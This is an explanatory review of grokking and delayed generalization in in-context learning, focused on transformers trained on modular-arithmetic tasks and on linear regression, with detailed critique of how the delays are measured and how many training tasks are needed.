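# Delayed generalization in in-context learning: why transformers fit the tasks they have seen before they can infer new ones

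## What are in-context learning and grokking, and where do they meet?

In-context learning is the use of examples in a model's input to perform a task, without changing the model. Grokking is when a neural network fits its training data early in training but only much later starts to do well on data it has never seen. Both appear together in small experiments where a network trains on many simple tasks and has to recognise each one from examples alone. Such a network can get the training problems right well before it can handle a task that was absent from its training. This lag is the delayed generalization of the title. Researchers have studied it mainly with arithmetic puzzles because these let them control exactly what the network has seen.

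### Training a transformer

The networks studied here are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or, in the arithmetic experiments, whole numbers. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The distinctive part of a layer is attention, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes step by step. Attention scores how relevant each token in the context is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens in those proportions. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

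A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes its predictions. They start out random. At each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function scores them (the loss is high when the right token got a low probability), and an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Most of the experiments below also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, built it into the widely used optimiser AdamW. In its simplest form the update is:

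new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − α × gradient of the loss

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the nudge, and λ is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step. In the standard software, λ is the learning rate multiplied by a weight-decay setting, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. A typical run in the arithmetic experiments has a peak learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight-decay setting of 2, so decay multiplies the weights by 0.9997 at each step at that rate. A weight that received no nudges from the data would lose half its size in about 2,300 steps, and the run lasts 200,000, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps pushing it back up.

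### Learning from the input

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3. Suppose the input reads "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, apple:" and the model continues with "pomme". The two complete pairs are the examples, and "apple" is the query. The latent task is to translate English into French, which the model has to infer from the examples because the input doesn't state it.

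So two processes can be called learning, and Brown and colleagues described them as an inner loop nested in an outer one. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights slowly and lastingly. The inner loop runs each time the model reads an input. During it, the weights stay fixed and the examples affect only the activations, the temporary values the network computes between input and output.

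Some theoretical work describes in-context learning as a change to the model's weights, although, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out, the hardware never carries out that change. Their paper, *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of the context on a transformer block's output is mathematically equivalent to that of a certain small change to the block's weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to more positions and more realistic blocks.

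Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its input or recognises a task from its training. This is very hard to settle for a large language model. Its training text surely contains plenty of French translation, and for a less familiar task, someone would have to show that nothing like it occurred in that text. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter writes all of them and knows which ones were used in training.

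### The original grokking result

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described grokking in January 2022, in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 96 + 2 equals 1 modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 follows 4. They trained it on a random part of one table and tested it on the remaining cells.

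Their best-known run used division modulo 97, a table of 9,312 cells, with half used for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. In the meantime, the loss on the held-out cells rose, so the network was growing more confident in wrong answers. Anyone who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had overfit.

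The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In another table, which combined permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the lower limit of 25 to 30% of the cells, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the two accuracy curves stayed close together. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training cells but did not generalise within the training budget, even with up to 95% of the cells.

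Weight decay can help generalization a great deal, but it isn't strictly necessary if training runs long enough. On the permutation table, it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other interventions, and most later work treats it as a key ingredient. But Power and colleagues turned it off for their famous million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can start.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, described grokking as "delayed generalization" and distinguished it from three other training outcomes. In "comprehension" the network generalises without the delay, in "memorisation" it never generalises, and in "confusion" it fails to fit even the training data. Changing the learning rate and weight decay could move a network from one outcome to another, and so remove the delay.

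More recent results fit the view that grokking happens under particular conditions. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained transformers on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. All five runs grokked 30,000 to 76,000 steps after fitting the training data, but across their experiments only a narrow range of weight decay produced grokking. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that smaller transformers can learn modular division with no delay, even when they could memorise the whole training set, while larger ones memorise first.

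In a run with a simpler kind of network, Manir and Rupa report held-out accuracy of about 19.9% before the jump. They describe this as near chance, but chance on 97 possible answers is about 1%. The accuracy was probably higher because this network adds the vectors for its two numbers before doing anything else, so it treats 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as the same problem, and about a fifth of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training set. If so, the network got those sums right from memory, and the held-out score partly measured memorization.

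### Holding out whole tables

In ordinary grokking, then, there is one table and the held-out items are cells of it. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, moved the test up a level. They used every rule of the form

z = ax + by (mod p)

with p = 29 in most experiments. Each choice of the pair (a, b) gives a different table, so there are 29 × 29 = 841 tables, each with 841 cells. The pair is the latent task, and the model never sees it. An input is a string of up to 32 triples (x, y, z), all from the same table, and the model has to predict each z from the triples before it. Some tables go into training. The others stay out entirely. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, took over the same design and framed the late arrival of success on held-out tables explicitly as grokking in in-context learning.

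The table below shows a training task with (a, b) = (1, 2), in a small version with p = 5. Rows give x, columns give y, and the blank cells were left out of training.

| x \ y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 2 | 4 | | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 3 | | 2 | 4 |
| **2** | | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | |

Filling in those four blanks is the problem that Power and colleagues set. Now take a table that never occurred in training, and suppose that the input holds two examples from it and a query:

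| x \ y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | | | | | |
| **1** | | 4 | | | |
| **2** | | 2 | | | |
| **3** | | | ? | | |
| **4** | | | | | |

The first table can't be used as it stands because it has a 3 where this one has a 4, but the two examples are enough to find the answer. When x goes from 1 to 2 and y stays the same, the answer changes from 4 to 2. That is a change of −2, or 3 modulo 5, so a = 3. Then 3 + b = 4 gives b = 1, and the query comes to 3 × 3 + 2 = 11, or 1 modulo 5. This method requires modular arithmetic and a way to infer a rule from examples, but no memory of the table.

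### Answers, tasks and methods

A model could do well on its training data by storing any of three things.

The model could store individual answers, such as the 4 in a particular cell of a particular table. It would still need the examples in the input, because the query (3, 2) has different answers in different tables, but it would use them only to look up the right entry. It would fail on the blanks in the first table.

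The model could store whole tasks. It would then hold the rule x + 2y, along with the rules for the other training tables, and use the examples to pick one. This would make it easy to fill in the blanks in a training table, but the model still couldn't complete a held-out table, because it hasn't stored that table's rule.

Or it could store a method for finding the task, like the calculation above. This method works on both seen and held-out tables, so it is a generalising solution. Stored answers and stored tasks are memorising solutions because they fail on held-out tasks.

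A model that stores whole tasks has generalised by the standard of Power and colleagues, since it fills in table cells that were missing from its training data. It also learns in context by any ordinary definition, because it gets better at identifying the task when given more examples. He and colleagues stress that their models perform in-context learning whether they match the input to a stored task or work the task out. A score that rises with more examples therefore cannot show which of the two a model is doing, and the model has to be tested on tasks missing from training to find out.

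Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had already seen all three behaviours in a different setting, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in a new way. Transformers trained on few tasks did well on those tasks immediately and gained nothing from examples. With more tasks, examples helped, but only on tasks from training. With many more (at least 8,192 in their main experiments), examples also helped on new scrambles and even on pictures of clothing. Each number of tasks had its own training run, so the results show the effect of task variety but not whether a single model passes through the stages in order.

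Models settle on stored tasks partly because stored tasks work better on the training data. In the p = 5 case, suppose the input holds one example, (1, 1) with answer 3. Five of the 25 possible tables agree with it, so a model that works from the examples alone cannot yet determine the rule. If only one of those five tables occurred in training, a model with stored tasks can already identify it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the same tradeoff for tasks that are random processes generating sequences of symbols. Identifying a known process takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one, but the network has to store every training process in its weights.

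How much a model has to store depends on what it memorizes. With p = 29, 512 training tables and 60% of the cells in use, it would have to store about 258,000 individual answers. If it stored the rules instead, it would need only 512 pairs of numbers, plus the arithmetic to apply them. A model that infers the rule from context needs no stored list, but it has to solve for the rule each time, and the training loss doesn't directly reward it for handling unseen tasks because the loss covers only seen ones.

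He et al. report that their transformers first learn to solve the training tasks and later, if those tasks are varied enough, develop a solution that also works on new ones. The measured delay depends on which points in training one chooses as its start and end. Whether this later generalization has the same causes as grokking on a single table is a separate question.

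## How is the gap between seen and held-out tasks measured?

The measured delay can depend heavily on both what the experimenter tests the model on and what score counts as success. Some of the reasons lie in the arithmetic itself, so this section first describes the exact format of the data.

### The sequences

In the testbed of He and colleagues, where z = ax + by (mod 29), the hidden pair (a, b) is called the task vector and the pair (x, y) the input vector. A full sequence holds 32 triples that share one task vector:

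x₁ y₁ z₁ x₂ y₂ z₂ … x₃₂ y₃₂ z₃₂

Each number is one token, and there are no brackets or plus signs, so a sequence is 96 tokens long and the vocabulary has only 29 entries.

A transformer makes a prediction at every position, but the loss here counts only the predictions of z:

loss = −(1/32) × [log P(z₁ | x₁, y₁) + … + log P(z₃₂ | all 95 earlier tokens)]

P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The x and y tokens are random, so the model could learn nothing from predicting them. One sequence contains 32 problems, the first with no examples and the last with 31. Qchohi and Rossi describe their format as a full context followed by a query, but their window is also 96 tokens, so their final query follows 31 complete examples too.

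### Four test sets

Training leaves out some tasks and some inputs. The 841 tasks and 841 inputs make 707,281 combinations. The table shows how these divide when training uses 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs. The symbols come from He and colleagues, and the labels come from Qchohi and Rossi.

| Tasks | Inputs | Symbol | Label | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | S train, i.d. | ID Train | 129,280 (18%) |
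| seen | held-out | S test, i.d. | ID Val | 86,016 (12%) |
| held-out | seen | S train, o.o.d. | OOD Train | 295,425 (42%) |
| held-out | held-out | S test, o.o.d. | OOD Val | 196,560 (28%) |

The word "train" in the third row describes the inputs, but no model trains on the combinations in that row. The appendix by Qchohi and Rossi counts tasks before a step that expands each one into a group of four, so a setting of 64 there is the same as 256 in their charts.

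The model sees the combinations in the first row many times during training. A batch has 1,024 sequences, or 32,768 triples, so each of the 129,280 combinations appears about once every four steps, or roughly 50,000 times in a run of 200,000 steps. Whole sequences are drawn at random and almost never repeat, because 32 inputs can be arranged in so many ways. "Training accuracy" in this testbed is therefore accuracy on new arrangements of familiar combinations, whereas the networks in the original grokking experiments were trained on the same items repeatedly.

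A held-out input also combines familiar tokens in a new way. The model has trained on the tokens 3 and 17, but not on the pair x = 3, y = 17.

He et al. describe the four test sets as sets of sequences, each built from one set of tasks and one set of inputs. All 32 input pairs in a bottom-row sequence, including those in the examples, therefore appear to be new to the model. A low score there is ambiguous, because the model might fail to infer the task from unfamiliar examples, or it might infer the task but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar query. A test with seen inputs in the examples and a held-out input in the query would distinguish between these two failures.

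The ambiguity matters for "out-of-distribution memorization", one of four outcomes that He and colleagues define. They set the threshold for success at 75% accuracy on each set. A model that reaches it only in the first row shows "in-distribution memorization", and one that reaches it only in the first two rows shows "in-distribution generalization". Success in all four rows is "out-of-distribution generalization". In "out-of-distribution memorization", the model succeeds on seen inputs, even for held-out tasks, but fails on held-out inputs. Despite the name, such a model has stopped relying on stored tasks, though it cannot handle new input pairs in the examples, the query, or both.

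### Chance and the best possible score

Random guessing gets 1 answer in 29 right, or 3.4%, and answering from the wrong stored table does no better. Subtracting one table from a different one gives (a − a′)x + (b − b′)y, which is zero in exactly 29 of the 841 cells, so any two different tables agree on 1 cell in 29. This is an advantage over testing on a single addition table, where a network can get some held-out sums right by remembering the same sums with the two numbers swapped.

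The ceiling depends on the number of examples. With none, all 841 tasks are possible. Suppose the first example is (1, 2) with answer 5. Then a + 2b = 5, and for each of the 29 values of b exactly one a fits, so 29 tasks remain. (The input (0, 0) would rule out no tasks, since its answer is always 0.) A second example identifies the task if its input is not a multiple of the first. For instance, (3, 6) with answer 15 rules out no more tasks, because it is the first example multiplied by three, but (1, 3) with answer 6 leaves only the task (3, 1).

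Two examples determine the task when x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ isn't zero modulo 29. Two inputs drawn at random from the full grid meet this condition about 96% of the time. Among three inputs, at least one pair meets it 99.9% of the time. A perfect solver with no knowledge of the training tasks would therefore score about 4% with no examples, 7% with one, 97% with two and nearly 100% with three or more.

After a single example, a model has an advantage on seen tasks because its stored tasks leave fewer candidates. With 256 stored tasks, nine or ten remain instead of 29. A gap between seen and held-out tasks this early is therefore not a failure to generalise. The comparison is fair later in the sequence, when there are enough examples to identify the task in both cases.

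Qchohi and Rossi report accuracy both on the final answer and averaged over all answer positions. On held-out tasks, the perfect solver just described would average only about 94% over all 32 positions, because its first two answers are mostly guesses. If generalisation were defined as reaching 95% on that average, the solver would never qualify.

### Difference and ratio

Let t_seen(θ) be the first training step at which accuracy on seen combinations reaches a threshold θ, and let t_held(θ) be the same for held-out tasks. There are two common ways to compare them:

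difference = t_held(θ) − t_seen(θ)

ratio = t_held(θ) / t_seen(θ)

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference to study how small language models learn grammar, and expresses it as a function of the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the grokking delay as the ratio. The following invented curves show how the difference and the ratio behave.

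| Training step | Seen combinations | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 91% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 30% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 78% |
| 60,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 200,000 | 99% | 97% |

If the crossing times are the steps listed, this single run has all of the following delays:

| Threshold | Seen | Held-out | Difference | Ratio |
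|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,000 | 40,000 | 38,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 60,000 | 55,000 | 12 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 40,000 | never | none | none |

As the threshold rises from 75% to 95%, the difference more than doubles while the ratio halves, so whether the delay in this run grows or shrinks depends on the measure.

The ratio has the advantage of staying the same if everything in training happens half as fast, whereas the difference doubles. But the ratio is less reliable when the model learns the seen combinations early. Suppose the experimenter tests the model every 1,000 steps and records crossings at 2,000 and 40,000. Each crossing could have happened up to 1,000 steps before it was recorded, so the true ratio lies between about 20 and 40, while the true difference lies between 37,000 and 39,000.

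The measured delay also depends on which test set marks its end. The delay starts when the model succeeds on seen tasks with seen inputs, and it can end when the model succeeds on any of the other three test sets. Ending it at seen tasks with held-out inputs measures something close to the original grokking delay. Ending it at held-out tasks, with either seen or held-out inputs, measures the task-generalization delay. A delay is hard to interpret without a stated test set, threshold and number of examples.

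He and colleagues, like Qchohi and Rossi, plot accuracy curves for their transformers. Qchohi and Rossi also define a delay formally, as a difference at 95% accuracy, but only for a much simpler linear model that they analyse mathematically. That model predicts a continuous number, so they first have to choose how small an error must be for a prediction to count as correct.

### Choices that move the number

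The right threshold depends on how well a model can score with only part of the method. Suppose a model can rescale a single example, going from (1, 2) to (3, 6), but can't combine two examples. (He and colleagues found this method in some of their models.) With 31 random examples, at least one will be a multiple of the query about 65% of the time, so the model would answer roughly two-thirds of held-out queries correctly. That would count as success at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

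Very high thresholds can exaggerate the delay in generalization. Song and Ye, working on ordinary grokking, required 99% accuracy on the training data but only 98% on the held-out data, because some runs stayed just above 98% for a long time before they matched the training accuracy. With a 99% threshold for both, those runs would have looked like grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes the same problem theoretically in a simple model, where the useful feature can be close to its correct strength while leftover irrelevant contributions keep test accuracy below the threshold. The measured delay then includes time spent removing those contributions after the relevant learning is mostly over.

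Accuracy also hides progress made before the correct answer becomes the most probable one. In an example from Zhao, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item, but accuracy stays at zero because a wrong answer is always slightly more probable. The loss would meanwhile fall from 4.6 to 0.8. A small further improvement could then raise accuracy from zero to 100%, so a sudden jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Loss can also distinguish guessing from confident errors when an accuracy of 3% is consistent with both. Spreading the probability evenly over 29 answers gives a loss of about 3.37, so a held-out loss well above that means the model is confidently wrong.

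Sampling noise also matters, because it tends to make a curve first cross an accuracy threshold too early. For their training curves, He and colleagues tested held-out tasks every 1,000 steps on 16 randomly drawn sequences. If each sequence contributes only its last answer, a model whose true accuracy is 60% will get at least 12 of 16 right, and so reach 75%, in about one test out of six. Over ten tests, it has an 84% chance of doing so at least once. He and colleagues averaged their curves over three runs, which reduces the noise, but a crossing time from a single run would be unreliable.

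One remedy is to require the score to stay above the threshold for several evaluations in a row. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a threshold of 98% on three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can repeatedly cross the threshold at high learning rates. In the 60% example, three lucky tests in a row would happen about once in 200 attempts.

Runs with identical settings also differ. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) puts this random variation at about 20% of the delay in ordinary grokking, so a 15% difference between two settings with one run each is very weak evidence that the settings affect the delay. How to summarise several runs depends on the question. Song and Ye took the smallest delay among ten runs to find the model size at which every run shows a delay. Qchohi and Rossi report medians over four runs.

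He and colleagues mapped outcomes in six-layer models using the best of three runs and early stopping, which means using a model from before the end of training. This is a sensible way to find out whether a setting can produce the ability at all, but it is much less informative about the typical run. If one run in three succeeds at some setting, the best of three will succeed about 70% of the time. In some of their runs, accuracy on held-out tasks also rose and later fell, so a map made with early stopping can show an ability that the fully trained model no longer has.

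A gap between two groups of test items can arise just because one group happens to be easier. To check for this, Muckatira and colleagues divided their items at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and compared the resulting lags with the real one. This check matters less for the modular testbed because its tasks all have the same form, though a few, such as z = 0 and z = x, are plainly easier than the rest.

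### Runs that never generalise

A run that never reaches the threshold on held-out tasks has no measured delay. It might have reached the threshold with more training, or it might never have, and the curves up to the end of the run can look the same in both cases.

Leaving out runs that don't generalise before training ends makes the average delay look shorter. Suppose five runs last 200,000 steps each. Three generalise, with delays of 40,000, 60,000 and 90,000 steps, and two don't. The average over the successful runs is about 63,000. The median over all five is 90,000, because the two failures count as longer than any delay observed. Stopping every run before the third one generalised would have lowered the average to 50,000, even though the models were the same. Manir and Rupa take a reasonable approach, leaving failed runs out of the mean but reporting how many there were. Song and Ye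 discard failed runs from their average learning times.

Researchers can also select which tests to include before they compute an average. Muckatira and colleagues kept only the grammar tests on which accuracy for the unexposed items eventually reached 80%. Six tests qualified, and they then dropped the one that showed no lag. Their results support the claim that delays occur, but the share of the remaining tests that show a delay can't be used to estimate how common delays are.

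Final accuracy does not measure how late a model generalises. Imagine a second run that reaches 95% on both seen combinations and held-out tasks at step 10,000 and ends at 97% on held-out tasks. On a chart of final held-out accuracy, it would look identical to the invented run in the table above, which took 90,000 steps longer to generalise. Most of the charts by Qchohi and Rossi that compare different numbers of tasks show final accuracy, so they show at which task counts models generalise but not how late. Even that comparison is complicated by training length, which was 100,000 steps in most settings but 200,000 in the one with 512 tasks. A model with 256 tasks that failed at the end might have succeeded if it had also trained for 200,000 steps.

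Test accuracy can rise late without lagging behind training accuracy. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) labels runs by the step at which test accuracy first reaches 99%. Runs with a weight-decay setting of 1 took about 3,400 steps on average, and runs with a setting of 2 took about 1,500. The cut-off between "grokking" and "early generalization" was placed between the two groups after the results were in. The groups clearly differ, but a cut-off based only on this step would also label a network "grokking" if it learned its training data slowly and generalized at the same time.

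## How many tasks, and which ones, must a model see before it can infer new ones?

In modular arithmetic with p = 29, transformers start to solve held-out tasks when they train on about 256 of the 841 possible ones. The figure comes from He and colleagues, who trained models with two, four and six layers for 200,000 steps each while varying the number of training tasks, T, and the fraction of inputs used in training. Their models hardly learned anything unless the tasks were chosen and the batches filled in a particular way, so the threshold partly reflects the training design. Experiments with linear regression suggest that the spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number.

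### Number of tasks and number of inputs

The two quantities in the sweep affect different abilities. With more inputs in training, models got better at new inputs on seen tasks, much as extra table cells helped in the original grokking experiments. With more tasks, they became able to solve held-out ones. For the six-layer models, with 75% accuracy as the threshold for success, the outcomes fall roughly into this pattern:

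| | Few inputs in training | Many inputs in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 256 tasks** | Succeeds only on the training combinations | Succeeds on seen tasks, with any input |
| **256 tasks or more** | Succeeds on any task, but only with seen inputs | Succeeds on any task, with any input |

The models that solve held-out tasks are less accurate on their training tasks. The drop is visible in six-layer models and drastic in two-layer models. He et al. take the drop as a sign that the models have switched from picking a stored task to inferring it.

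A small drop is unavoidable if the score averages over every position in the sequence. An ideal solver with 32 stored tasks can often identify the right one after a single example, so it would average about 96%, while an ideal solver with no stored tasks would average about 94%. A drop of more than two points needs another explanation. A likely explanation for the two-layer models is that they mostly rescale a single example, a method that can answer only about two-thirds of the queries. That limit would apply to both seen and held-out tasks.

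The two-layer models also skip one of the outcomes. As T grows, they go straight from memorising the training combinations to solving held-out tasks, and at no task count in between do they handle new inputs on seen tasks only. He and colleagues attribute this to the small model's low capacity. (Their appendix also states that the four outcomes hold at the other depths, which is hard to square with a two-layer model that skips one.)

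When the same team repeated the six-layer experiment with larger moduli, p = 37 and p = 47, the models had to train on more tasks before they could solve new ones. But the number of possible tasks also grows, to 1,369 and 2,209. Training on the same 30% of them would take 417 tasks at p = 37 and 672 at p = 47, so needing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean needing a larger share. The learning rate was also a third lower in these runs, so some models may not have finished learning after 200,000 steps.

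### More examples can make things worse

T also changes how a model responds to additional examples from a held-out task. He et al. measured the loss at each position in the sequence at the end of training. With few training tasks, the loss on held-out tasks rises as the examples accumulate. We would expect this from a model that picks among stored tasks, because each example rules out more of them and the model assigns more probability to a wrong one.

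With more training tasks, the loss jumps after the first example and then falls. At T = 512 the jump is gone at all three depths, and each further example lowers the loss.

Models of different depths differ most at T = 256. At the end of training, the two-layer models fail to use examples from held-out tasks. The four-layer models show the jump and then a clear improvement. The six-layer models, which had solved held-out tasks earlier in the run, have mostly gone back to memorising. The middle depth does best, and He and colleagues suggest that two layers offer too little capacity and six too much. This ranking may depend on the settings, because they tuned the learning rate and weight decay only on two-layer models and reused those values for the deeper ones.

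They also report that models trained on more tasks need fewer examples to reach good accuracy. This is a little surprising, because an ideal solver with 32 stored tasks could nearly always identify the right one from two examples, and no solver without stored tasks could do better. If models trained on few tasks need more than two examples even on tasks they have seen, they are matching examples to stored tasks quite inefficiently.

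### What the curves show about timing

The results so far compare models trained on different numbers of tasks, not one model at different stages of training. For example, accuracy on seen tasks drops from models trained on few tasks to models trained on many. This doesn't show that a single model's accuracy on seen tasks falls during training when it learns to infer new ones.

The claim that a model learns its training tasks first and new ones later is based on training curves that He and colleagues plotted for models trained on 60% of the inputs. With few training tasks, accuracy on held-out tasks stays low throughout. With 256 tasks, the six-layer models learn to solve held-out tasks, then lose that ability as training continues. Some four-layer models lose it too, though training on more tasks or more inputs prevents this loss.

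Neither He and colleagues nor Qchohi and Rossi report the delay in steps. Their curves support the claim that models solve held-out tasks later than training tasks, but they don't give a measured delay to compare across task counts or depths.

The curve for held-out tasks also uses held-out inputs, so some of the lag might come from the new inputs rather than from inferring new tasks. A third curve, for held-out tasks with seen inputs, would show how much of the lag comes from the inputs.

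Some models also lose the ability after gaining it, so their accuracy rises above the threshold and later falls back below it. A delay measured to the first crossing doesn't account for the second. Two runs could have the same delay even though one keeps the ability for 150,000 steps and the other for 5,000.

### A second grid

Qchohi and Rossi trained six-layer models on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tasks, with six input fractions from 30% to 80%, and ran each combination from four random starts. They used two training methods for every combination. The first was AdamW followed by the Laplace approximation, which estimates a range of plausible values for the weights in the last layer. The second was IVON, an optimiser that maintains a mean and a spread for every weight during training.

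On held-out tasks with seen inputs, both methods reach high accuracy from 256 tasks upwards, whatever the input fraction. This is the same threshold that He and colleagues found, but the evidence here is better in one respect, because this grid shows the median of four runs at the end of training, while theirs showed the best of three runs with early stopping. A typical run with 256 tasks can therefore still have high accuracy on these held-out tasks when training ends.

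Held-out tasks with held-out inputs are harder. Models solve them only at the highest task counts, and success also depends heavily on the fraction of inputs seen in training. The AdamW models succeed over a fairly broad range of settings, but the IVON models come close only when training covers the largest fractions of the inputs. Both kinds of model trained on the same grid of tasks and inputs, so no task count is enough on its own for this test, and success also depends on the optimiser.

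The two teams seem to disagree about six-layer models trained on 256 tasks, which lose the ability to infer new tasks in the earlier experiments but still have it at the end of Qchohi and Rossi's runs. Part of the explanation may be the test set, because the earlier experiments found the loss on held-out inputs, while Qchohi and Rossi's uniformly high scores are for seen inputs. Qchohi and Rossi also stopped training at 100,000 steps and used a weight-decay setting of 1 instead of 2. By their last step, the learning rate had dropped to 10% of its peak, whereas at the same step in the earlier experiments it was still near 60%. Total weight decay over a full run was about a quarter as large as in the earlier experiments. Training may have ended before the ability would have faded, or these settings may prevent the loss altogether.

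The second grid isn't a fully independent check, because it uses the same method of choosing tasks and building batches.

### Getting the models to train at all

When He and colleagues first tried to train a transformer on many modular tasks at once, the loss typically stalled near 3.0. That corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the right answer, barely better than guessing. To prevent this, they changed how they selected the tasks and composed each batch.

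The tasks were chosen in groups of four that form a rectangle in the grid of coefficients. For example, the tasks (2, 7), (2, 11), (5, 7) and (5, 11) combine each of two values of a with each of two values of b. This was meant to make a task easier to learn, because if the model has already seen one of the task's coefficients in another task, it only has to work out the other.

Every batch also contains the same number of sequences from each training task, and all tasks share the same inputs. With 256 tasks and 1,024 sequences, a batch has four sequences per task. All 256 tasks use the same four strings of 32 input pairs, and only the answers differ. He and colleagues believe that this prevents confusion from the same pair (x, y) appearing in different places with different answers. Sharing inputs may also help because the inputs then carry no information about the task, so the model can't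 reduce its loss by exploiting chance associations between particular inputs and tasks. Including every task equally also makes it harder for training to settle on a solution that handles only a few tasks.

Even with this design, learning starts very unevenly. In a four-layer run with 256 tasks and 80% of the inputs, the model learned six tasks almost at once and the rest later. The six were (5, 26), (21, 23), (28, 27), (3, 9), (10, 10) and (5, 9). If the model was guessing on the other 250, its average accuracy at that stage would have been under 6%, so these early successes would barely show on an ordinary accuracy curve.

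None of the six is an obviously easy task like z = x. They also provide little evidence about whether shared coefficients help. Two of the fifteen possible pairs share a coefficient, (5, 26) with (5, 9) and (3, 9) with (5, 9), and a random draw would produce about one such pair.

The batch design seems to be the essential part, since He et al. report that they could not get the model to train without it. They present it as a way to learn many tasks with reasonably sized batches, so it is unclear whether much larger random batches would also work.

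The evidence that the rectangles help is weaker. The paper also includes a map of results for six-layer models trained on randomly selected tasks, still using the special batches. It draws no conclusion from this map. The experiment couldn't cleanly isolate the effect of the rectangles, because it also used a lower learning rate and the best of two runs instead of three.

Because the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed across the sweep, other quantities change along with T. The table lists these quantities for runs of 200,000 steps with 60% of the inputs.

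| Training tasks | Share of all tasks | Distinct input sequences per batch | Times each combination appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4% | 32 | 406,000 |
| 64 | 8% | 16 | 203,000 |
| 128 | 15% | 8 | 101,000 |
| 256 | 30% | 4 | 51,000 |
| 512 | 61% | 2 | 25,000 |

A model trained on 32 tasks sees each combination of task and input sixteen times as often as a model trained on 512. Some of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from less repetition, which makes memorising harder. The six-layer models trained on 256 tasks are consistent with this, since they went back to memorising when training continued. One could separate the two explanations by training the 512-task models sixteen times as long as the 32-task ones and checking whether they still solve held-out tasks.

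### Spread as well as number

In the modular experiments, the held-out tasks are scattered among the training tasks. Holding out a whole region of the task space is a harder test. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this with linear regression, where the quantities are real numbers and do not wrap around.

Each of their tasks is a list of ten weights, w. Each input x is a list of ten random numbers, and the answer is the weighted sum

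y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

The transformer reads a sequence of up to 50 such inputs with their answers and learns to predict each answer from what came before. Each task's weights form a vector of length one, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The angle between two points measures how different the tasks are, from 0° for identical tasks to 180° for tasks that give opposite answers to every input.

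Goddard and colleagues drew the training tasks from a cap, meaning all the points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. They trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole. They drew a new task for every training sequence, so each model saw about 7.4 million tasks.

When the training cap was smaller than about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside it and worse on tasks outside it. With larger caps, they did almost equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole, which is 60° from the nearest training task when the cap is 120°. Training on a very large number of tasks is therefore not enough if they all come from too small a region. The failure is gradual, though, and caps of 45° or more already gave some useful accuracy at the far side.

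In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the models had to generalize to only the remaining 6%. However, the threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, and in three dimensions the same cap covers only 75%. A 105° cap in ten dimensions covers slightly more, about 78%, but is not enough for the models to generalize to the rest of the sphere. So the distance from the training tasks to the farthest new ones seems to matter more than the share of the space that training covers.

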